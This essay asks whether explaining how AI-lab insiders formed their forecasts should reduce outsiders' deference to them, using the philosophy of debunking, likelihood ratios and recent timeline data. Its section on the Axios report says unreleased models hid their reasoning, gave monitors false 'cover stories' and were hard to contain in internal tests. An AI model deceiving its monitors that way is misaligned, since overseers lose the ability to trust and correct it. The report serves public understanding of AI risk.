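# Whether explaining how insiders came to their AI views should change deference to them

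## Who are the insiders, and what does deferring to them mean?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. People who work at these companies often expect faster progress than people elsewhere do, and some of them expect greater danger. For example, in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cut his estimate of the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, which points to late 2028 or 2029 (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts had given a median date of 2050 for AGI (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

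A common reaction to figures like Hassabis's is "they only believe that because they work there". Wladawsky-Berger (2025), writing about the same panel, quotes a politer version from The Economist, which says that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". People who say this are explaining where a belief came from, not disputing any fact about AI, and they expect the listener to trust the belief less as a result. Distrusting a belief because of its origin requires an argument, which they don't give.

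### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a current or recent employee or leader of a company that trains frontier AI models. Some cases are borderline. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now makes forecasts at the AI Futures Project, an outside group, and how long he counts as "recent" is a judgement call. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks of 2026 studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR's people are outsiders by this definition, but they had access that outsiders almost never get. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes "industry leaders", some of whom may well work at labs, so it isn't purely an outside group either.

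Insiders also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. A company's official position also need not match what its staff think. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that most Anthropic employees may or may not share the company's official forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. When someone reports what "the labs" believe, the evidence is often a remark by one executive or a post on a company website.

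### Three kinds of claim

Insiders make claims about what present systems do, when more capable systems will arrive, and how dangerous those will be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains all three kinds of claim.

OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also disclosed that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. It said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems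 repeatedly improve their own capabilities. News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over such a process if nobody constrained it.

Outsiders can check these kinds of claims to very different extents. Someone with access can test a claim about present systems, and METR did. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), 凤凰网 reported. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and concluded that it handles far shorter tasks in real work than the well-known forecasts project. Progress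 could easily be fast on METR's index, which combines tests that mostly have a clear goal and a checkable result, and slower on the messy everyday research Naam looked at. The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the dispute is about data that already exist.

A predicted date can't be checked that way until it has passed. Claims about danger are even harder to check, because if nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it and prevented the harm. Outsiders' estimates are available for comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's estimates include the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

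People move from one kind of claim to another, sometimes without noticing. The AI Futures Project does this openly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took METR's estimate of Anthropic's present pace, ran it through several models and extrapolations, and arrived at a much earlier date for AI that can replace human AI researchers. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. A reader could accept METR's estimate and still reject the models.

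### How far apart the forecasts are

Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also revised his forecast, raising his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in late 2026. The table lists both men's forecasts alongside others that come with fuller definitions.

| Forecaster | Stated | Forecast | What has to exist by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, in Inc. Russia | Late 2026 | 65% before 2028 | "AGI"; no fuller definition with the figure |
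| Demis Hassabis, in Hunt | October 2026 | Two to three years | "AGI"; no fuller definition with the figure |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 (a target) | An AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision |
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them alone than have the best human researchers and no AI |
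| The same group | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | AI that can automate all white-collar work |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Superforecasters, same survey | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, same condition | The same |
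| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 survey | Median 2047 | Machines that outperform humans at every task |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

The panel's forecast of 2050 is more cautious than it looks. The question was when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The forecast also assumes that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is rough because the figures are medians of different answers. The panel's overall probability therefore reaches 50% some time after 2050. Hassabis expects AGI at a time when the panel's probability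 is still well below 20%.

Definitions probably explain quite a lot of the gap. OpenAI's target and the panel's median don't contradict each other, because a supervised system that does AI research is much narrower than one that beats strong professionals in law, accounting and every other desk job. But anyone who accepts both dates has to believe that about 22 years will pass between the two systems. Many people who expect short timelines think the gap would be brief, because the first system would help build the second. Wording can change forecasts a lot. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of human labour was 69 years later, in 2116. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions drive some of the disagreement among forecasters, but that a substantial part remains when people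 share both definitions and information.

Some outsiders expect AI sooner than some insiders do. The AI Futures Project, an outside group, has a shorter timeline than OpenAI's target implies. Working at a lab therefore can't be the whole explanation of why people expect AI soon, although this group did get its most important evidence from inside a lab. On average, insiders do expect faster progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what lab leaders have warned of.

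Some of the outside forecasts already look too slow. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before METR published on Anthropic. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR added a model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had been the least accurate, expecting progress to be too slow, while company leaders had expected it to be a little too fast. Eighteen months is a short period, and being right about next year's tests is not the same as being right about AGI, but these results make it hard to treat the panel's view as neutral and the insiders' view as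 the deviation that needs explaining.

### Deference by degrees

Deference means moving one's own probability towards someone else's because they hold it, without having checked their reasons. Deference comes in degrees. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028 at 20%, and an insider puts it at 80%. The outsider stays at 20% if she ignores the insider and moves to 80% if she defers completely. If she gives the insider's figure a weight of one half, she ends up at 50%, and a weight of one tenth takes her to 26%.

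Being convinced by someone's argument is different from deferring to them, though in practice the two mix. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute, the computing power that goes into building models, can't explain Anthropic's speed-up. The public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this, 凤凰网 noted, so readers have to take that step on trust. METR also estimated that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, which it described as a guess. Lifland and colleagues built on that 80%, so they were partly modelling and partly deferring to METR. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi was impatient with everyone who changed their minds at this point, and asked whether they had really needed three people from METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Someone who had suspected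 the labs of marketing could reasonably have needed that.

A likelihood ratio helps us work out how much weight an insider deserves. It is the probability of a report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the outsider is again at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and an insider tells her that the automated researcher will arrive on time. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that insiders would say this with probability 0.8 if it were going to happen, and with probability 0.2 if it weren't. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Multiplying her odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%.

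The outsider's update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on the insider's confidence or credentials. If insiders would say "on time" with probability 0.8 whether or not it were true, the ratio would be 1 and the outsider should stay at 20%. "They only believe that because they work there" is a reason to ignore insiders altogether only if it means that they would be equally likely to say the same thing either way, which is a strong claim. A more modest critic might say that the ratio is 2 instead of 4. The outsider should then still move, but only to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

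The outsider can go wrong when she applies this to several insiders. If a second one agrees with the first and she multiplies by 4 again, she gets to 80%, and a third takes her to 94%. This is correct only if each report adds new information given the others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post, raises the concern that everyone may be updating on everyone else's timelines when all of them go back to the same ten or so people. If the second and third insiders are only repeating the first, the outsider should have stopped at 50%. The post suggests asking people how they arrived at their number as well as what it is.

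### Three origin stories

An origin story is a causal account of how a person or group came to hold a belief. Three of them compete to explain why insiders expect so much of AI:

- Exposure: they have used systems and seen results that outsiders haven't, and this changed their minds.
- Selection: people who already expected rapid progress were likelier to join the labs, or are likelier to get a hearing, and the job itself changed nobody's mind.
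- Incentives: they gain money, status or influence if people expect rapid progress, and the gain shifts what they believe or say, whether or not it is true.

There are also explanations for how outsiders came to their AI views. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests there may be a selection effect at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, because the people who answer its AI questions seem to be unusually interested in AI.

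It can be hard to tell the stories apart even in a single case. Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, read as a student about scaling, the practice of improving models with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and decided that human-level AI would probably arrive around 2030. That was why she applied to a frontier lab, which hired her in 2023. Since then she has watched AI agents go from botching short scripts to finishing jobs in her own codebase that used to take her most of a week. Most of her savings are in company shares, whose price depends on what investors think AI will be able to do. She now tells friends who ask that she expects human-level AI in 2028.

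In one sense, Ruth believes this because she works at the lab, since she wouldn't have seen those agents otherwise. A friend who says she believes it because she works there is probably thinking of her shares. Someone who knew her as a student would point out that her view was already close to 2028 before she joined. All of these explanations could be right, and asking Ruth may not settle the matter, because she doesn't know what she would believe today if the lab had turned her down.

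## When does the cause of a belief count against it?

In logic, the genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. If a chemist dreams of a formula and the formula then passes every test, the dream is no objection to it. By the same standard, Ruth's shares are no objection to her forecast, because whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 depends on chips, algorithms and investment, not on one engineer's savings.

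Learning what caused a belief can weaken the reasons for holding it without showing that it is false. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, imagines learning that someone hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis doesn't show that the belief is false, since the hypnotist could have picked the right city. But once she knows about it, her feeling of certainty gives her no reason to say Portland, because she would have that feeling either way. She should set the feeling aside and go back to whatever she would otherwise think about Maine. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the belief is false, but debunking requires only the sound conclusion that she has less reason to hold it than she thought.

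The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied even this. On his view, as Vavova sets it out, you should drop a belief if you have no good reasons for it, whatever its history. If you do have good reasons, learning the history doesn't remove them, and you can "count it as a piece of luck" that your upbringing inclined you towards what they support. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore the most damning evidence of their own error, so long as it was about their thinking and not about the subject itself. Dworkin accepted that consequence, but it is a hard one to accept. It means that the hypnosis victim who happens to have an atlas at home can keep her belief without opening the atlas again to check that she read it properly.

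### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more ordinary example than hypnosis, from his own life. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He thought the two schools equally good, but Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he had to admit that in some sense he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

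Cohen found this disturbing, but he couldn't see what to do about it. If a history like this makes a belief irrational, then most people's beliefs about religion, morality and politics are irrational, including those of people who have thought hard about them. He suggested setting the problem aside.

Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences are very common, and most of them do no harm. Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, points out that hunger may be what made you open the cupboard and form beliefs about what is in it. Hunger isn't evidence that there are cookies inside, but it only led you to look, and your beliefs are based on what you saw. Ruth could be in the same position if she had joined the lab for the salary. The salary has no bearing on when human-level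 AI will arrive, but it led her to a job where she could watch the agents.

Ruth also differs from Cohen in a way that people who say "because they work there" tend to overlook. The split between Oxford and Harvard was suspicious because both sides had the same arguments, so a difference in evidence couldn't explain it. But people inside and outside the labs have different evidence. You would expect their views to split by employer if insiders were biased, but also if insiders had simply seen more.

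### Is it only disagreement?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, asked whether facts about a belief's causes can by themselves count against it. He distinguished two kinds of debunking. In undermining debunking, the belief was justified at first, and learning its cause removes the justification. A student who trusts her biology textbook has good reason to believe what is in it until she discovers that it is thirty years out of date. In blocking debunking, the cause prevents the belief from ever being justified, whether or not the believer finds out. A novelist who thinks his manuscript is brilliant purely because he wants it to be was never justified in thinking so.

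Critics of lab staff rarely make clear whether they mean that a belief was never justified or that its holder should now be less sure of it, and the two claims need different evidence. A critic would have to know how Ruth actually reasoned to show that her forecast never had any justification. Knowing how owning shares tends to affect people's judgement may be enough to show that she should be less sure of it now.

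White compares two situations Cohen might be in. In Correlation, philosophers disagree about the distinction and their graduate school predicts which side they take, as Cohen found. In No Correlation, they disagree just as much, but their school doesn't predict their side. Cohen seems to have no more reason to worry in Correlation, because in both cases plenty of able people who know the arguments think he is wrong. If so, the correlation gives him no additional reason for doubt, and his worry was about ordinary disagreement.

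An obvious test is to remove the disagreement. White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it had would reject the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry. He explains that clever philosophers can make a strong case even for false views, so Harvard's hypothetical students would probably have followed their professors, just as Oxford's real students probably followed theirs. White thinks this worry is still about disagreement, but with hypothetical people.

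Vavova replies that this shows at most that bad influences and possible disagreement go together, not that the disagreement is what gives us reason to doubt. Somebody could have disagreed with any belief, so possible disagreement can't be much of a reason for doubt unless we should doubt everything. She also gives cases where nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, everyone would agree, but learning this should still shake their confidence. On her account, disagreement and bad influence are both evidence of error, but often of different kinds of error. Two people who get different answers to a sum will suspect a slip, but when opinion divides by graduate school, a systematic error is more likely.

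The dictator case seems to refute the claim that only disagreement matters. White's comparison is still a useful warning against counting the same thing twice. An outsider who has already become less confident in short timelines because so many experts reject them shouldn't become less confident again just because the people who accept them work at labs. She needs a reason to think the people at labs are more likely to be wrong than the experts who disagree with them.

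### "How lucky that I wasn't primed"

Vavova's main example, Primed, is an imaginary experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you that it does, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email to say that, for half the subjects, the video contained subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that all of them came to believe what the cues suggested. The experimenters can't tell you which group you were in.

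A subject can't defend her belief by replying that pet therapy does work, that she remembers how compelling the data were, and that she was therefore lucky enough not to be primed. A primed subject would remember the data as equally compelling and could give the same reply. Yet one of the experimenters, who has also read the data and formed a view, can properly say "how lucky that I wasn't primed". She might have been primed too, but only in the sense that anyone might be adopted or a brain in a vat. The subject, unlike the experimenter, knows that she has been through a procedure that had a 50% chance of distorting her judgement.

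A subject who learns that she may have been primed should be less confident in her belief, but she doesn't have to abandon it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that unprimed people who find such data compelling are right 90% of the time, and primed people 50% of the time. A subject who is equally likely to be in either group should be 70% confident. She should be 78% confident if the email had put her chance of having been primed at 30%, and 62% confident if it had put that chance at 70%.

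Vavova derives the Good Independent Reason Principle from cases like this. Under this principle, if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must adjust your confidence in it by as much as that reason warrants, as far as you are able. "Mistaken" here also covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident. The reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments and evidence for it. Otherwise, a primed subject could rule out priming by going back to the data and finding them compelling again.

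How the principle applies to Cohen depends on what else he knows. Suppose he thinks Oxford and Harvard are equally good at finding philosophical truth, and there is a truth to find about the distinction. Then one school's graduates are wrong, and he should be less confident because he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard's. He can't argue that Harvard must have been the worse school on this point because its students got the answer wrong. But Vavova also imagines that W. V. Quine, at Harvard, was hugely charismatic and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was a total bore. Harvard students would then have been more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma, and Cohen could say so without relying on any view about the distinction. In that case, he could reasonably consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford.

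The principle only applies when there is a positive reason to suspect error. Vavova contrasts it with a more demanding one, on which you must lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. White thinks something like the demanding principle lies behind worries such as Cohen's, and he distrusts it because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody can establish that all of their own thinking is reliable without using some of it. People arguing about AI easily slip into the demanding version. "You can't rule out that your shares have influenced you" is true of Ruth, but everyone has some possible influence they can't rule out. The original principle would apply to her if there were reason to think that people in her position do go wrong. To correct for an influence, she would also need to know which way it pushed her.

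Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, makes the idea of independence more precise. A medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours works out a drug dose from a patient's chart. He can't dismiss the worry about fatigue on the grounds that the chart supports that dose, because that relies on the reasoning in doubt. But he can use facts *about* his reasoning, such as the fact that he checked the dose twice.

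In another of Christensen's examples, you and a friend do the same simple addition. You get 17, having checked it several ways with pencil and calculator, and your friend, who also seemed to be using a pencil and calculator, announces 13. You should go on believing 17, because two clear-headed people who both checked that carefully would hardly ever get different answers. One of you is therefore probably confused, careless or joking, and you know it isn't you. This is a better justification than saying that the answer is 17, and you could have given it before seeing the sum.

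A good reason for trusting your own judgement over someone else's is one you could have written down before either of you gave an answer. Ruth gives a good reason when she says that she has worked with these systems for three years and her friend hasn't, but not when she says that her friend can't be thinking clearly because anyone who was would see that AI is coming by 2028.

Some philosophers would try to avoid the problem by holding that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. Cohen and his Harvard counterparts could then disagree without anyone being irrational, and perhaps so could the AI researchers whose disagreements the RAND review described. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards, through wishful thinking or a bad memory, and that learning of an influence can be evidence that they have. Even if everyone is rational, someone deciding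 whom to believe still needs to know who is right, because forecasts that AGI will first arrive in 2028 and in 2050 can't both be true.

Silva attacks White more directly. He takes White's position to be that learning of an irrelevant cause can never, by itself, reduce the confidence you are justified in having, and tries to derive a contradiction from it. His example is Reggie, a theist who hears a lecture presenting about two dozen arguments for God's existence, researches their premises and becomes justifiably confident. Reggie also justifiably believes that his evidence supports exactly this degree of confidence. Later he learns that people who find such arguments convincing have typically grown up in religious communities, as he did, and his confidence drops a little.

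Silva says that Reggie's drop in confidence is reasonable, at least in the sense that nobody could blame him for it. But if White is right, the discovery has not changed Reggie's justification, so he is still justified in thinking that his evidence supports his earlier, higher confidence. He is then reasonable both in believing that he should be more confident and in not being more confident. Silva thinks nobody can be reasonable in both ways at once, and concludes that White's position should be rejected.

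The weak point in Silva's argument is the claim that the slip is reasonable. A defender of White could say that it is an understandable mistake that stops being reasonable once Reggie is clear about what his evidence supports. Silva knows of nobody in the debate who has rejected the claim, but that may be because nobody had used it against them. Even if his argument works, it shows only that learning about a belief's cause *can* lower justified confidence. We still need something like Vavova's principle to determine when it does, and by how much.

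### From the believer to the outsider

Ruth can go back over her reasons, but a friend who has only heard her say "2028" can only treat her belief as testimony. The value of that testimony depends on whether Ruth would have said something else if the facts had been different.

Ruth's friend needs to know whether Ruth's forecast would change if the facts about AI were different but her job were the same. Suppose AI were really advancing slowly. If Ruth, with the same job and shares, would still say 2028, her forecast is no evidence about AI. If she would probably say 2040, it is some evidence, whatever she would have believed as a schoolteacher. "You only believe that because you work there" means that Ruth would believe something different if she worked elsewhere. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether her forecast depends on the facts. A witness to a car crash believes there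 was a crash only because she was standing on that corner, and that is no reason to trust her less.

A cause of a belief is truth-sensitive if it would probably have produced a different belief had the facts been different. The likelihood ratio measures this for the insider's report as a whole by comparing how probable the report would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. An origin story should lower an outsider's trust if it brings these two probabilities closer together, because whether the insider makes the claim then depends less on whether it is true.

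The table uses the earlier example, in which an outsider gives OpenAI's automated researcher a 20% chance of arriving by March 2028, and an insider tells her that it will arrive on time. All the figures are invented.

| What the outsider learns about the report's origin | Chance of "on time" if true | Chance of "on time" if false | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
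| The insider took the job because it was near her parents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Half of all insiders would say "on time" whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| All insiders would say it whatever the facts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| The insider is relying on internal tests that would very probably have revealed a delay | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |

The insider works at the lab because she lives near her parents. Living near them is therefore part of why she believes what she does, but it doesn't change the ratio.

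In the third row, the half who would say "on time" regardless contribute 0.5 to both columns, and the other half contribute 0.4 and 0.1, as before. Bias lowers the ratio mostly by making false reports more common, from 0.2 to 0.6 here. Even if only a quarter of insiders would say "on time" regardless, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 2.1. But even when half of them would, the outsider should still raise their estimate from 20% to 27%.

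None of the origins in the table lowers her estimate below 20%. For that, insiders would have to be more likely to say "on time" when it was false than when it was true. This could happen, for example at a company that puts out reassuring statements only when a project is in trouble, but it would have to be argued for separately. Someone who concludes that AI must be further off than he had thought just because insiders own shares does commit the genetic fallacy.

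The last row is a vindicating explanation, one that makes a belief more credible. In the limiting case, described by Silva, you learn that the fact itself caused your belief in it, so your belief must be true, and you will usually be better justified than before. "She only believes it because she saw the test results" has the same form as "she only believes it because she works there", but it supports her belief.

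The same cause can support one belief much more than another. If the agents Ruth works with were worse, she would have seen them fail, so her experience supports what she says about current agents. It supports her forecast much less, because the agents of 2026 might look much the same whether human-level AI was two years away or fourteen.

Outsiders also need a reason to discount a belief that is independent of their disagreement with it. Christensen imagines owning an excellent almanac that puts the population of Barcelona above 1.6 million, while his friend Jocko has one that puts it below. If the almanacs are equally good, he can't conclude that Jocko's is wrong simply because it disagrees with his. He could discount it if he knew that its publisher had paid high-school students to gather figures by asking around on Reddit. An outsider who says that 2028 is so absurd that only someone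 with shares could believe it is discounting the forecast because she disagrees with it. Her doubts about 2028 are already in the 20% she started from, so if she also uses them to cut the ratio from 4 to 1, she counts them twice. She could instead adjust the ratio using what she knows about how people at labs arrive at forecasts, or how well their earlier forecasts turned out.

Outsiders have some reason to suspect their own judgment. The least accurate forecasters in Todd's comparison were superforecasters and the general public, most of whom presumably don't work at labs. This evidence is modest, but it meets Vavova's standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of when AGI will arrive. An outsider may therefore feel lucky not to work at a lab, and free to judge those who do, without being in the same position as the experimenter, who was entitled to feel lucky because she had no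 particular reason to think she had been primed.

How Ruth came to her view matters less once her friend can check her arguments. If Ruth explains how she got to 2028, and her friend can follow each step and test each premise, the friend no longer has to rely on her word. Dworkin is nearly right about such cases. An argument is equally good whoever makes it, and a reader can check a mathematician's proof without knowing her motives.

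Outsiders can usually check only parts of an argument about AI timelines. For instance, a reader of METR's report on Anthropic has to trust METR's judgment that training compute can't explain the speed-up, so whether METR was independent enough to judge fairly matters more for that claim than for the ones she can check. Motives can also affect which arguments she hears. An insider might give her five sound reasons to expect AGI soon and leave out a sixth consideration that points the other way, and checking the five wouldn't reveal the omission.

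### Which explanations people treat as debunking

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo's *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations* reports five online experiments with American adults on whether people actually judge origin stories by truth-sensitivity.

In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who holds a belief, such as that there is a God, that germs cause some diseases, or that killing animals for food is wrong. A brain scan shows that a certain region was active when he expressed it. Some participants read that this activity usually accompanies true beliefs, some that it usually accompanies false ones, and the rest only that it accompanies beliefs on that subject. They then rated how Michael's confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.36 when the activity usually accompanied true beliefs and −0.40 when it usually accompanied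 false ones. So participants took reliability into account when told about it, except that they didn't think Michael should lose confidence in his moral beliefs, even when the activity usually accompanied false beliefs.

Surprisingly, the group who read only a scientific explanation of Michael's belief, with nothing about truth or falsehood, also thought he should become more confident, by 0.83 on average.

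Plunkett and colleagues suspected that these people had assumed Michael's brain was working as it should. In the second experiment, 107 participants read that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Those who then read that this region of Michael's brain was working "normally" still thought he should become more confident (+0.75). Those who read "abnormally" thought, on average, that his confidence should hardly change (−0.06). The pattern was similar but weaker in a third experiment, with 258 people, which added explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and child development.

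"Normal" can mean common or working properly. The fourth experiment tested these meanings separately. In it, 196 people read a realistic story about belief in God and the brain's temporal lobes. Whether the pattern of brain activity was common or rare made no difference. People thought Michael should become more confident if the activity came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" (+0.39) and less confident if it came from a defect (−0.45).

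People apparently use proper functioning as a stand-in for reliability. This is sensible for eyesight, but it could mislead in both directions for forecasts. A healthy, well-run company full of sane people could produce badly overconfident forecasts if everyone were enthusiastic and nobody faced consequences for being wrong, while an obsessive who had fallen out with all his colleagues might do better.

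Applying these results to AI labs takes some extrapolation. None of the explanations involved money, employers or wishful thinking, and participants judged what Michael should believe, not how much someone else should believe him. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers excluded about as many people as they kept, many for failing reading checks, though the main results held when they added back the excluded people who had finished.

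The fifth experiment is probably the most relevant to arguments about insiders. In it, 539 participants read about a supposed discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism by normal or abnormal brain function. They then rated, among other things, whether they would accept the finding and whether it belonged in a science class. Atheists were more sceptical of the finding when it traced atheism to abnormal rather than normal function. When it explained belief in God, they were more sceptical of the normal explanation. Theists showed no reliable difference, so only atheists showed evidence of bias, and the overall effect was small. If people treat explanations of AI forecasts in the same way, someone who already thinks 2028 is absurd will too readily accept that Ruth says it because of her shares, while Ruth will be too reluctant to accept that explanation.

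## Does working inside a lab improve a forecast?

Exposure is the only one of the three explanations for insiders' views that should raise deference to them. The size of the increase depends on what insiders see before everyone else and whether seeing it makes them good judges of what it means.

### What insiders see first

Anthropic gave METR much of what a well-placed employee could see. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the company's training efficiency over the years, figures for computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Insiders can also hear about failed training runs, while outsiders mostly see models good enough to release, so working inside a lab needn't make people expect AI sooner. If Ruth had watched several large runs fail, she might now be more cautious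 than her friend.

Lab staff also use AI far more heavily than most people do. In a follow-up to its September post, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. It estimated that the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Someone with an ordinary subscription would struggle to find this out herself.

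The length of the insiders' head start is harder to establish. METR's report on Anthropic describes three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When METR published on 5 November, the public still couldn't use the oldest model, so insiders' lead on it was at least three to four months, though this is only one model at one company. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI* that lab staff work with models the rest of us may not see for "a year or two", but he gives no data to support this.

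### The Axios report

The lead would grow if companies stopped releasing their best models, and some of their staff are now debating whether they should. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false "cover story" about it. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

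An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that staff were worried.

If a model deceived its monitors in a test last month, the people who ran the test know about it and outsiders don't, so the employees deserve a good deal of deference on this point. But the article doesn't give a number for "many" employees, some of its sources work outside the two companies, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The researcher's remark about models smarter than people is also a prediction, since nobody inside or outside a lab has seen such a model.

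### How far a head start reaches

A four-month lead can't explain why Hassabis expects AGI about two decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. An outsider can correct for the lead by assuming that the best existing model is four months ahead of the best one she can use, which moves her forecasts about four months earlier.

Private evidence matters much more if it reveals a change of pace. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to data from newer, unreleased models. A milestone ten years away at the old pace would be 5.9 years away at 1.7 times that pace and 5.3 years away at 1.9 times, so the newer data would move the forecast about seven months earlier.

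The uncertainty in METR's estimate makes a bigger difference than that. Its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 puts the milestone anywhere from 6.7 to 3.6 years away, and these figures all assume that the new pace lasts. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks, but it looked only at the next 12 months. It also wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

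### When people with the same access disagree

Some of Mills's insider sources think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others think the companies should stop training new ones. METR and Anthropic also read some of the same private data differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

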